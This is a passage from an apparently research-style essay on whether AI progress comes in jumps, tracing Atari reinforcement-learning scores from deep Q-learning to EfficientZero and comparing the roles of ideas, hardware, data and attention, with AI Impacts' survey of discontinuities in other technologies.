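The network trained by UCT beat deep Q-learning on every game except Pong, where both were nearly perfect. On Q\*bert it scored almost seven times as many points. The comparison is unequal because UCT needs access to the state of the game during training and Q-learning does not, so Guo's method cannot be used without a perfect simulator. But the results show that Q-learning, not the network, was holding the 2013 scores down.

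### How large was the jump?

Whether there was a jump depends on which programs one counts. UCT already played most of these games better than deep Q-learning would, so deep Q-learning did not raise the overall record for computer programs. The jump appears only among programs that learn from the screen and play in real time. This category is reasonable, since people also play without saving and reloading the game at every step, but it is narrower than all programs that play Atari games.

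AI Impacts' formula requires an earlier trend, and this category had hardly any. The median over the seven games was 8% for the first linear learner and 16% for its improved version, but both results date from 2012. A line through two points in the same year is so steep that deep Q-learning falls below it, so the discontinuity is zero. If we date the first result to 2010, when Yavar Naddaf introduced the BASS features, the trend is four percentage points a year and the discontinuity is about 7.5 years, or about two years on a logarithmic scale. With so few earlier results, the estimate can't be narrowed beyond a range of zero to seven or eight years.

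The gain probably looked larger than it would have a few years later, because the benchmark was new. The earlier scores came from a handful of researchers who wanted a starting point for comparison, and their learners had trained on far less experience than the 2015 program. The later linear learner reached a median of 36%, more than half of the way from 16% to 53%. This comparison is rough, because that learner trained on at least five times as many frames as the 2013 program and was tested under slightly different conditions. Some of the games were also easier than the early scores suggested. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) notes that Andrej Karpathy beat Pong with a single hidden layer of 200 units and a simpler learning rule.

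On Breakout, however, the improved linear learner reached only 153%, against 560% for the 2013 network. Liang and colleagues found that deep Q-learning did best in shooting games and in games where the player must take in the whole screen, while their features did better in some games with rare rewards. Better features would have closed part of the gap in the average score, but not the gap in the games where deep Q-learning did best.

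Parr, who teaches the subject at Duke University, thinks that surprisingly little changed in the method between TD-Gammon and deep Q-learning, but that the effect on researchers was at least as large as TD-Gammon's. After years of frustration, they now wanted to apply reinforcement learning to everything. The number of Atari results grew quickly. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned that evaluation methods had become so diverse that scores from different papers were hard to compare.

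## What did ten years of refinement add on Atari?

Later refinements raised Atari scores by more than deep Q-learning's first success had. The 2015 program, DQN (deep Q-network), had a median score of 79% of human level on the 57 games that became the standard set. By 2019 the best program given the same amount of play reached 731%. Other researchers reduced the amount of play needed, and by 2021 a program could match DQN's typical score after two hours of each game instead of 38 days.

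### Six improvements in one program

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers published many changes to DQN. Six of them became standard:

- Double Q-learning corrects a bias towards optimism. The learning target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is usually too high. If two actions are both worth 5 and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the larger one averages 5.5. In the double version, the main network picks the next action and the target network supplies its value, so a lucky overestimate in one network does less damage.
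- Prioritised replay trains more often on surprising steps. In a typical setting, a step with nine times the prediction error comes up three times as often.
- Duelling networks estimate separately how good the situation is and how much better or worse each action is than the average. When the choice of action hardly matters, the program can learn the value of the situation from whichever action it took.
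- Distributional learning predicts a probability for each of 51 possible totals instead of one average. A certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 then no longer look the same.
- Multi-step learning adds up the real rewards of the next few steps before it relies on an estimate, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards faster.
- Noisy networks explore by adding random noise to the weights, which training can reduce, instead of choosing random actions.

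In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined all six in one program. The table shows median human-normalised scores on the 57 games after 200 million frames.

| Program | Median score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 79% |
| DQN with double Q-learning | 117% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% |
| Double Q-learning and prioritised replay | 140% |
| Double Q-learning and duelling networks | 151% |
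| DQN with distributional learning | 164% |
| Rainbow (all six) | 223% |

The gains from the separate improvements overlap heavily. Multiplied together, the gains from the five improvements in the table would have raised DQN's score to about 7 times its original level. Rainbow, which combines those five with multi-step learning, raised it to 2.8 times.

In the ablation, Hessel and colleagues removed one part of Rainbow at a time. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning mattered most, and the full program beat the versions without them on 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning was the next most important, although removing it made no difference during the first 40 million frames. Noisy networks helped on the whole. Removing duelling networks or double Q-learning barely changed the median, even though each had brought a clear gain when it first appeared. Hessel and colleagues suspect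 that double Q-learning had little overestimation left to correct because Rainbow limits its predicted totals to between −10 and 10.

Rainbow matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames, which took less than 10 hours on one GPU. DQN's full run took 9.5 days, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level of play was more than 20. The true gain may be lower, since DQN may have come close to its final score well before the end of its run. At Rainbow's own level of 223%, the gain may be infinite, because DQN might never reach that score, however long it trained.

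### Scores with almost unlimited play

After Rainbow, the highest scores came from programs that played far more.

| Program | Year | Median score | Frames per game | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 79% | 200 million | 9.5 days, 1 GPU |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 223% | 200 million | 10 days, 1 GPU |
| Ape-X | 2018 | 434% | 22.8 billion | 5 days, 376 processor cores and 1 GPU |
| R2D2 | 2018 | 1,921% | 37.5 billion | 5 days, hundreds of cores and 1 GPU |
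| MuZero | 2019 | 2,041% | 20 billion | 12 hours, tens of TPUs |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 2019 | 731% | 200 million | 12 hours |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 1,933% | 90 billion | many copies of the game in parallel |

*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, which ran 360 copies of a game at once. The copies together produced about 50,000 frames per second, and a single GPU learned from the most surprising steps. Ape-X used a variant of Rainbow without some of its parts, so most of the gain over Rainbow probably came from having 114 times as much play.

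R2D2, which followed six months later, was a refinement but also a jump in its own right. It gave the network a memory of earlier frames and more than quadrupled the median score with only 1.6 times as many frames. It was about two years ahead of the trend from DQN to Ape-X on a logarithmic scale, and 12 years ahead on a linear scale.

MuZero brought AlphaZero's tree search to Atari without access to the console's internal state. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the reward, the value and the best next actions after an imagined sequence of actions. The search uses these predictions. The search was more useful for training than for play. The trained network played well with almost no search, and searching longer than in training added little. But when the researchers replaced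 MuZero's training objective with Q-learning on Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

R2D2 and MuZero still failed completely on a few games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to pass the human baseline on all 57 games. The program builds on R2D2 and adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One network learns 32 strategies that differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to later rewards. The program chooses among them with an upper-confidence rule like the one UCT uses to choose moves in Go.

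Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last one, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. In Skiing, the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run. DQN's discount of 0.99 reduces such a distant penalty to almost nothing, but with Agent57's highest discount, 0.9999, a reward one minute away keeps 91% of its value. Using 0.9999 for every game made training unstable, so the program had to pick it only where it helped.

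In 2013 deep Q-learning raised the median score on seven games from 16% to 53%, a factor of 3.3. Rainbow's gain over DQN was slightly smaller, a factor of 2.8. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that re-examines its old games, scored 9.3 times as high as DQN with the same number of frames, which is almost twice the first gain on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differ. MuZero also no longer uses Q-learning, so one could call it a new idea instead of a refinement. The refinements took almost five years, whereas the first gain came about 18 months after the benchmark appeared.

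### How quickly the necessary play fell

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, measured how many frames of play the best program at each date needed to reach a fixed score. For DQN's median score, the number halved about every 11 months. For the scores of three later programs, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. The best scores at any amount of play doubled every 12 months, while the best scores at 200 million frames doubled every 23 months. From this difference, he concluded that about half of the progress came from more play and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per frame.

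Progress was uneven even on this measure. Little improved in 2016, and then distributional learning led to several quick gains. Dorner suggests that researchers had made the easy improvements by 2015 and needed a new idea to find more.

His figures come from published learning curves, and the designers of the early programs had little reason to limit the number of frames used in training. Changing Rainbow's settings so that it updated the network more often made it over ten times as efficient when play was scarce. Some of the measured trend may therefore reflect a new interest in learning from less play.

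The same doubt applies to the largest later gain. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, rebuilt Agent57 so that it passed the human baseline on all 57 games in 390 million frames. At Dorner's rates, a 200-fold saving would take between 6 and 11 years, but this one took two and a half. But Agent57 had been designed for generality, with little concern for how many frames it needed, and the factor of 200 depends on the slowest game. On the median game the saving was 35-fold, which came about two years sooner than an 11-month halving time would predict.

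### Learning from two hours of play

In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the Atari 100k benchmark. It uses 26 games that need little exploration and allows 100,000 decisions per game, or 400,000 frames, which take just under two hours to play. The table gives human-normalised scores, with DQN's full run for comparison.

| Program | Year | Frames per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
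| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | 220% | 96% |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 400,000 | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | 400,000 | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 400,000 | 190% | 116% |
| BBF | 2023 | 400,000 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 400,000 | 243% | 129% |

SimPLe, Kaiser's program, learned to predict the game's next images and practised in the simulated game that those predictions produced. SPR kept Q-learning but also trained its network to predict its own internal description of future screens, so it could learn even when there was no reward. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which added a similar prediction to MuZero. EfficientZero was the first program to beat the human baseline on both mean and median scores after two hours of play.

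BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), returned to Q-learning with a much larger network, frequent updates and periodic resets of some weights. Its mean score was higher than EfficientZero's but its median was lower, and it passed the human baseline on 12 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero.

These programs need less play mainly because they do more computation per frame. At its best setting, BBF updates its network eight times per decision, while DQN updates once every four decisions. BBF's network also has about 39 million weights, compared with DQN's 1.7 million. By a crude count, BBF therefore does roughly 730 times as much computation per frame. It uses 500 times fewer frames, so its total computation is at least as large as DQN's. BBF is an enormous improvement where play is hard to collect, as it would be for a robot, but by this count it has no compute-equivalent gain over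 DQN.

Progress has slowed since then. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named *EfficientZero V2* (2024) as the record holder. Its own program was designed to train faster than earlier programs of its kind while reaching a similar score. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reusing each piece of experience more often on four games. More reuse helped at first, but beyond a certain point scores fell on some of the games.

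A larger network does not always help. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) scored programs by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all results. BBF scored 84% at a setting that used less computation than its best one. Widening its network to about five times as many weights lowered the score to 72% and took 14 times as much computing time. Averaging the estimates of five separate BBF networks gave a score of 96% with eight times the computation, still below the 104.5% that BBF reached at its best setting in 2023.

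### The dispute about EfficientZero

EfficientZero came out during the 2021 debate in which Christiano and Yudkowsky had also discussed AlphaGo. On 3 November, Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked to him like a "straight-up" falsification of Christiano's view of modern AI. He did not consider the task peripheral, because MuZero came from DeepMind's main line of work towards general AI. He also said he couldn't tell how many frames MuZero would have needed to reach the same score.

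Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, noted that EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best, which he found large but "not crazy". Yudkowsky replied that ratios of scores mean little and that the right question was how much more play or computation the old method would need to catch up. Shah accepted this in principle but warned that Atari learning curves often flatten out, which makes such a figure noisy. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. He wanted to know how fast the benchmark had been improving, how many people had worked on it, and whether anyone had tuned MuZero for so little play.

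The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero Reanalyze would need about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's view had to "either defy or excuse" such a gain, and that if the excuse was that nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, the same could be true of the research that eventually leads to general AI. Beth Barnes, another participant, was puzzled that DeepMind had not already tried such an obvious idea, which people had discussed around 2018.

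Christiano answered the next day. He could believe the factor of four, though he thought the true factor was probably larger. He guessed that MuZero was a 2-fold improvement on the method of a year before, which was perhaps a 4-fold improvement on its predecessor. Gains of 4, 2 and 4 in successive years did not seem remarkable to him. SPR, from a small academic group, held the previous record, and EfficientZero roughly combined SPR's predictions with MuZero's search. He thought that combining the two would be enough to beat the record by a good margin. He argued that a jump becomes less likely as more people work on a problem, but its probability never falls to zero. He put the probability of events like this one at about 10% or somewhat more.

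Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that DeepMind does consider learning from little data important for general AI, so its lack of effort would count against Christiano's theory. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about this benchmark. He said that learning an Atari game in two hours is mostly learning to see and has almost no economic value. Ngo asked why, in that case, DeepMind had put so much work into Agent57.

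Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on general AI coming from a crowded, profitable field. Christiano said it did, more or less. He said a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view if it led to a major application, for example if EfficientZero turned out to be crucial for robotics. Yudkowsky replied that if EfficientZero's result was weak evidence because the task had no commercial value, so were many of the smooth trends that seemed to favour Christiano. Christiano said EfficientZero was "also quite gradual" compared with Yudkowsky's scenarios for the arrival of powerful AI, and offered to bet on future benchmarks. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to name an event on which Christiano would have a strong opinion.

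The size of the jump supports Christiano. By his own guesses, the amount of play needed fell 8-fold in the two years before EfficientZero, halving every eight months. At that rate a further 4-fold drop would take 16 months, and it came in 12. Even a 10-fold drop, the largest Yudkowsky suggested, would have been only 15 months ahead of the trend. The median scores are also consistent with steady progress. SimPLe, SPR and EfficientZero appeared about 16 months apart, and EfficientZero is 2.3 years ahead of a straight line through the other two but exactly on trend on a logarithmic scale. However, Atari scores can't settle Yudkowsky's argument about neglected research, which concerns whether the decisive advance will come from a crowded field and doesn't depend on the size of the jump.

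### What the scores leave out

Small differences in the test rules can change a score as much as a refinement does. Machado and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about when a game ends, which actions the program may use and whether to report its best or its final performance. They recommended using all 18 actions, withholding the signal for a lost life, and averaging over the last part of training. They also proposed "sticky actions", where the console repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the program's new one, so a program that has memorised a fixed sequence of moves fails. Recent work follows much of this advice. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, averages the last tenth of training over five runs and gives a margin of error.

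The choice of average can even reverse a ranking. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared their program with MuZero on three of them:

| Average over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 90% |

MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and about the same as random play on Venture. The Beam Rider score raises the mean, but the median doesn't reflect how extreme either score is. Only the capped mean penalises a program for games it can't play. MuZero's median is higher here than the 2,041% that Schrittwieser and colleagues reported, so such figures are best read loosely.

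"Human level" on this scale is the score of DeepMind's games tester, which is far below what the best human players achieve. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed using human world records as the reference. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average world record at 123,000% on the usual scale. LBC, the best program it lists, averages 11,236% on that scale but only 77% when a world record counts as 100%. No program had reached an average of 80% on the world-record scale.

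### A learning rule found by machine

People designed all the earlier learning rules. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in October 2025 by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a rule that a computer found. A second network, the meta-network, takes in data from a program's play and sets the program's learning targets. Some of these targets are for predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Many programs train at once, and gradient descent adjusts the meta-network so that the programs earn more reward.

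Disco57, the rule found on the 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean of 1,386%, higher than MuZero and every other existing rule, and training with it took less computing time than MuZero. The search needed about 600 million steps per game, which Oh and colleagues equate to three ordinary experiments on the whole set. Disco57 also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that played no part in the search, which suggests that the rule was not merely fitted to the Atari games. Oh and colleagues found that the rule uses the program's later predictions to correct its earlier ones, as Q-learning does, and that its unspecified predictions tended to change just before important events, such as a large reward.

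## Did the ideas cause the jumps, or the computers and data that came with them?

In three of the four cases, the central idea was more than ten years old when it worked, and computers had become at least several hundred times faster in the meantime. The fourth, AdaBoost, came five years after the first proof that boosting was possible and needed no new hardware.

| Case | Earliest form | Version that worked | Years between | What had changed | Groups close to it |
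|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | Schapire's three-way vote, 1990 | AdaBoost, 1995 | 5 | A missing technical piece: votes set from measured errors | One for boosting, though bagging gave much of the gain at the same time |
| ReLU in deep networks | Fukushima's layered network, 1969 | AlexNet, 2012 | 43 | GPUs, ImageNet, dropout | Three with rectified units in 2009–2011 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Brügmann's Gobble, 1993 | Crazy Stone and UCT, 2006 | 13 | Processors about 400 times as fast, and a tree to guide the playouts | Two in the same year |
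| Deep Q-learning | TD-Gammon, 1992 | DeepMind's program, 2013 | 21 | GPUs, AlexNet's code, the Atari benchmark | One |

The length of each gap depends on what counts as the idea. If the idea behind AlexNet is the convolutional network trained by gradient descent, and not ReLU alone, the gap began in 1989 and lasted 23 years.

Three common explanations for such jumps lead to different predictions. If the field lacked an idea, the new method should have worked on the computers people already had. If the idea existed but computers were too slow for it, its early versions should have worked poorly, and several groups should have succeeded at about the same time once machines were fast enough. If attention and funding caused the jump, the number of people working on the problem should have risen before or along with the scores.

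### Could the methods have run earlier?

AdaBoost could have run on the computers of 1985. Suppose a decision tree took one second to train in 1995. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, it would have taken about 100 seconds in 1985, and a hundred boosted trees would have taken less than three hours. Many researchers would have waited that long to cut their error by a quarter. They first lacked proof that boosting could work, and then a version that did not require them to know beforehand how much better than chance the weak learner would do.

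By the same arithmetic, however, AlexNet's training run of five to six days on two GPUs would have taken about 600 years at 1989 speeds. DQN's 9.5-day run would have taken about a thousand years in 1992. In *Helping robots see the big picture*, Yann LeCun says his own field failed in the 1980s because "we just did not have the computers that we needed." The piece adds that researchers lacked the data too.

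Go falls between these extremes. In *Monte Carlo Go*, Brügmann (1993) adapted simulated annealing, a method from physics that searches for a good solution by making random changes. He had no search tree and too few playouts. Coulom added the tree in 2006, probably some time after computers had become fast enough for it. A computer five years older than MoGo's would have managed about a tenth of its 20,000 to 300,000 playouts per move, and the refined MoGo needed only 3,000 to beat GNU Go in most games on the small board. By this rough estimate, the idea could have worked about five years earlier.

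### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Sutton (2019) makes the best-known case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have always ended up beating methods built on human knowledge. Expert knowledge helps at first, he says, so researchers keep adding it, but the gains level off while computers keep getting cheaper. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

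Go supports Sutton's argument in the long run, since AlphaGo Zero overtook every earlier program without using any human games. But according to the British Go Association, processors were still doubling in speed every two years in 2006, and the best Go programs hardly benefited because their algorithms did not scale. Monte Carlo tree search then let programs use faster processors to play better. Sutton allows for this, since he says that researchers also had to find a way to use the extra computing power well. His argument explains which kind of idea wins much better than it explains when someone will find it.

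Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, adds that the kind of hardware matters as well as its speed. An idea can succeed because it happens to suit the machines and software of its time, and for decades neural networks did not suit them. Training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small, independent calculations. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely in sequence and spends much of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory through a single channel, whereas a GPU does many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

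Researchers had known since the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel machines. Several companies and laboratories built special computers, but without a mass market nobody could afford to keep improving them. Video games eventually created that market. Software also held the field back, because the favourite AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules and were clumsy for networks.

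Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so few people can test it at scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips built around the Transformer could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

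### Was data the real limit?

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* compares six famous advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari in 2015. On average, the key algorithm was about 18 years old at the time of the breakthrough, and the key dataset was less than three years old. For Atari, Q-learning was 23 years old and the Arcade Learning Environment was two. The essay suggests that the algorithms for many future breakthroughs are already in the literature but still need good data.

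For AlexNet this is at least partly right, since Mishkin and colleagues found that it would have lost most of its lead if trained on only a third of the photographs. But the comparison is weak support for a general rule. The six cases are hand-picked, and an advance on a benchmark can't be older than the benchmark, so a short gap between them partly reflects how people recognise breakthroughs. A dataset may also appear when it does because computers have just become able to use it. The Atari benchmark isn't a dataset in the usual sense, because the program produces its own experience by playing. The games had been on sale since the late 1970s, and the benchmark added convenient software and a shared score.

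In Atari experiments by Liang and colleagues, better features raised scores more reliably than more training did. They first gave their linear learner features for relative position and the same 5,000 games of practice as the original learners. On 41 of 53 games, it scored higher than the original learners did with any of the four older feature sets. When they then trained it for 200 million frames, under slightly different test conditions, its scores rose on six of the nine games they used for tuning and fell on three. Adding features for movement and objects, still with 200 million frames of training, raised the scores on eight of the nine.

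### Attention came afterwards

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep-learning model in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than the 21 of the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. Private investment in AI start-ups also grew, from 7 billion dollars in 2012 to 40 billion in 2018.

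So attention can't have caused AlexNet's leap, although it helps explain why the error kept falling so quickly afterwards. The earlier lack of attention may have made the leap look bigger, though. Neural networks were improving on smaller image sets before 2012, but the contest's results didn't include that progress. If someone had entered convolutional networks in 2010 and 2011, AlexNet would probably have been a smaller step.

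AdaBoost and Monte Carlo tree search also came from a few people with modest resources, and many others joined later. Increased attention from researchers explains AlphaGo much better, because its new method came with a large, well-funded team.

### New programs on old computers

Running a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one, tests what caused a jump more directly than comparing dates, which can only suggest a cause.

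*Measuring hardware overhang* does this for chess. Its author ran Stockfish 8, a strong program without neural networks, against versions of itself that could examine fewer positions, and worked out how old a computer each version represented. Stockfish reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, at the speed of an ordinary 1994 PC. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. The better algorithm had the same effect as about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

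The advantage shrank at the speeds of even older machines, where no algorithm can do much. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, performed worse than Stockfish on slow hardware and needed about twice as much compute to reach an Elo rating of 3,000. These results came from simulations, which gave the "old" computers more memory than a real 1994 PC probably had.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one. Good home computers became eight times as fast over the same period, so algorithms contributed five doublings and hardware three. The paper attributes 50% to 70% of the progress in Elo points to algorithms. All the games were very fast, so the shares may differ at tournament speed. An attempt to go back further failed because Rebel 6,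 a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish on the same machine, a result too one-sided to measure the difference in strength.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) used a real computer from 1999 to test SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any choice of values for a logical formula's variables makes it true. This problem comes up in checking chip designs, for example. The table shows how many of 200 formulas the best solver in each group solved within 15 minutes.

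| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The new computer alone added 20 solved formulas and the new solvers alone added 33, but the two together added 122. More than half of that gain came from combining them, so it can't be credited to either alone. AlexNet shows the same pattern, since each of its ingredients seemed to account for most of its lead.

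### The step that efficiency measurements miss

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the standard measurement for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. Over the same seven years, hardware following Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient. Together, the two gains make AlexNet's result about 480 times cheaper to reproduce.

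The figure of 44 is somewhat uncertain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would have lowered the figure to 30. Changing the learning-rate schedule often altered the later networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

A more important limitation is that the count starts with AlexNet. Suppose an old method would need 1,000 units of compute to reach some level, a new method reaches it with 10, and refinements bring this down to 1. Measuring from the new method's first success gives a tenfold gain, but the whole gain is a thousandfold, and most of it came from the original idea. Hernandez and Brown therefore think that 44 may greatly underestimate the progress in algorithms. They suggest that the step to a new capability might cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more, and that a scaled-up DQN could easily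 have needed over 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

These are guesses, and there may be no definite answer, because an old method might never reach the new level. But the direction of the error is clear, and Go gives some idea of its size. By a crude extrapolation, Crazy Stone would have needed 65,000 times as much compute to match AlphaGo, while KataGo's later improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about 50. The SAT comparison misses a major gain in the same way. Solvers that learn from their dead ends transformed the field in the late 1990s, but all three of the "old" solvers already did this.

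### Would the jump have come without its inventor?

If several groups are close to an idea, losing one of them makes little difference. Suppose $n$ groups work independently, each with a constant chance of success per year and an average wait of $T$ years. The first success then takes $T/n$ years on average, and removing one group delays it by

$$\frac{T}{n-1} - \frac{T}{n} = \frac{T}{n(n-1)}$$

In this model, when each group takes six years on average to find the idea, removing one group delays it by three years if there were two groups, one year if there were three, and about four months if there were five. If there was only one group, then without it the idea would not arrive until someone else took up the problem.

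Monte Carlo tree search was invented independently at least twice in 2006, by Coulom and by Kocsis and Szepesvári, and Bouzy had come close before them. If any one of these people had not worked on it, progress in computer Go would probably have been delayed by a year or two at most. Rectified units also came from several sources, and other activation functions would have worked almost as well. Boosting depended more on Freund and Schapire, but without it, bagging would still have provided most of the gain for decision trees.

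Deep Q-learning is harder to judge. Only DeepMind published a working version in 2013, although every component was public. Other groups may have been close and changed their plans when they saw the result, so counting published versions can miss independent efforts. It can also overcount them, because groups that read each other's papers are not independent. MoGo's team built on UCT, and DeepMind used AlexNet's GPU code, so a delay to AlexNet might have delayed the Atari result too.

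If an idea had arrived later, its jump might have been larger, because computers would have kept improving in the meantime. The chess experiment's title calls this buildup of unused compute a hardware overhang. If Monte Carlo tree search had appeared in 2009 instead of 2006, the first programs to use it would have run on processors about four times as fast. In MoGo's matches against itself on the small board, two doublings of playouts added roughly 200 to 300 Elo points, so the new programs would have started about that much further ahead of the old ones.

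## How common are such jumps?

The four cases can't show how often a new idea produces a jump, because people remember them for the jumps they produced. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 ideas and ten of them produce a jump. If histories of the field mention all ten, but only one in a hundred of the others, they will mention about 20 ideas. Half of those will have produced a jump, although the true rate is 1%. A fair estimate needs a list of ideas chosen without regard to whether they produced jumps.

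No list of such jumps exists for AI. The closest evidence, from surveys of other technologies and of algorithms in general, suggests that big jumps account for roughly a tenth of progress, though each survey defines a jump differently.

### AI Impacts' 38 trends

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In many cases the earlier data were too sparse or noisy for the departure to mean much. Only 14 discontinuities were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of them:

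- the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC)
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable (1858)
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866)
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919)
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the atomic bomb (1945)
- the first intercontinental missile (1957)
- a ceramic superconductor (1987)

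On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from these large, robust jumps, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. In the 12 trends that had at least one such jump, the share was 38%.

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and offered a bounty for suggestions, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But the bound applies only to jumps of a century or more. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of its trend by their calculation, so a field could have a jump of that size every decade without adding to the 14%.

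Few of the ten events seem to have come from a single new idea. The atomic bomb and the superconductor followed discoveries in basic physics, and the bridge relied on a new theory of bridge design. The transatlantic flight came once steadily improving aeroplanes had enough range. Others probably happened mainly because somebody wanted the thing built. Grace notes that the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and that the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The gun's makers wanted to frighten Parisians, and a gun with that range may have been feasible long before anyone had a use for it.

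Jumps were much more common in some kinds of trend than in others:

| Kind of trend | Example | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Main performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 1 |

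A feature is something desirable that isn't the main point of the work, so one determined builder can push it far beyond what anyone else has bothered to attempt. Chess ratings and error rates are closer to what AI developers are trying to improve, so they are more like the trends in the third row. None of those six trends had a jump equal to a century of progress, but six are too few to establish a rule.

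Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI: the ImageNet error rate and the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. Neither had a discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress. The largest jump in the chess ratings, in 2008, was equal to four years. The ten-year threshold is demanding, since at 50 Elo points a year a program would have to gain 550 points in one year to reach it. But the chess ratings are a much better test than the ImageNet error rate because they cover 34 years rather than two.

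Jumps also tended to come with a change in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 material it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that someone should check, but it fits AlexNet and Monte Carlo tree search on the full Go board, both of which began a period of faster improvement.

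### A list made for another purpose

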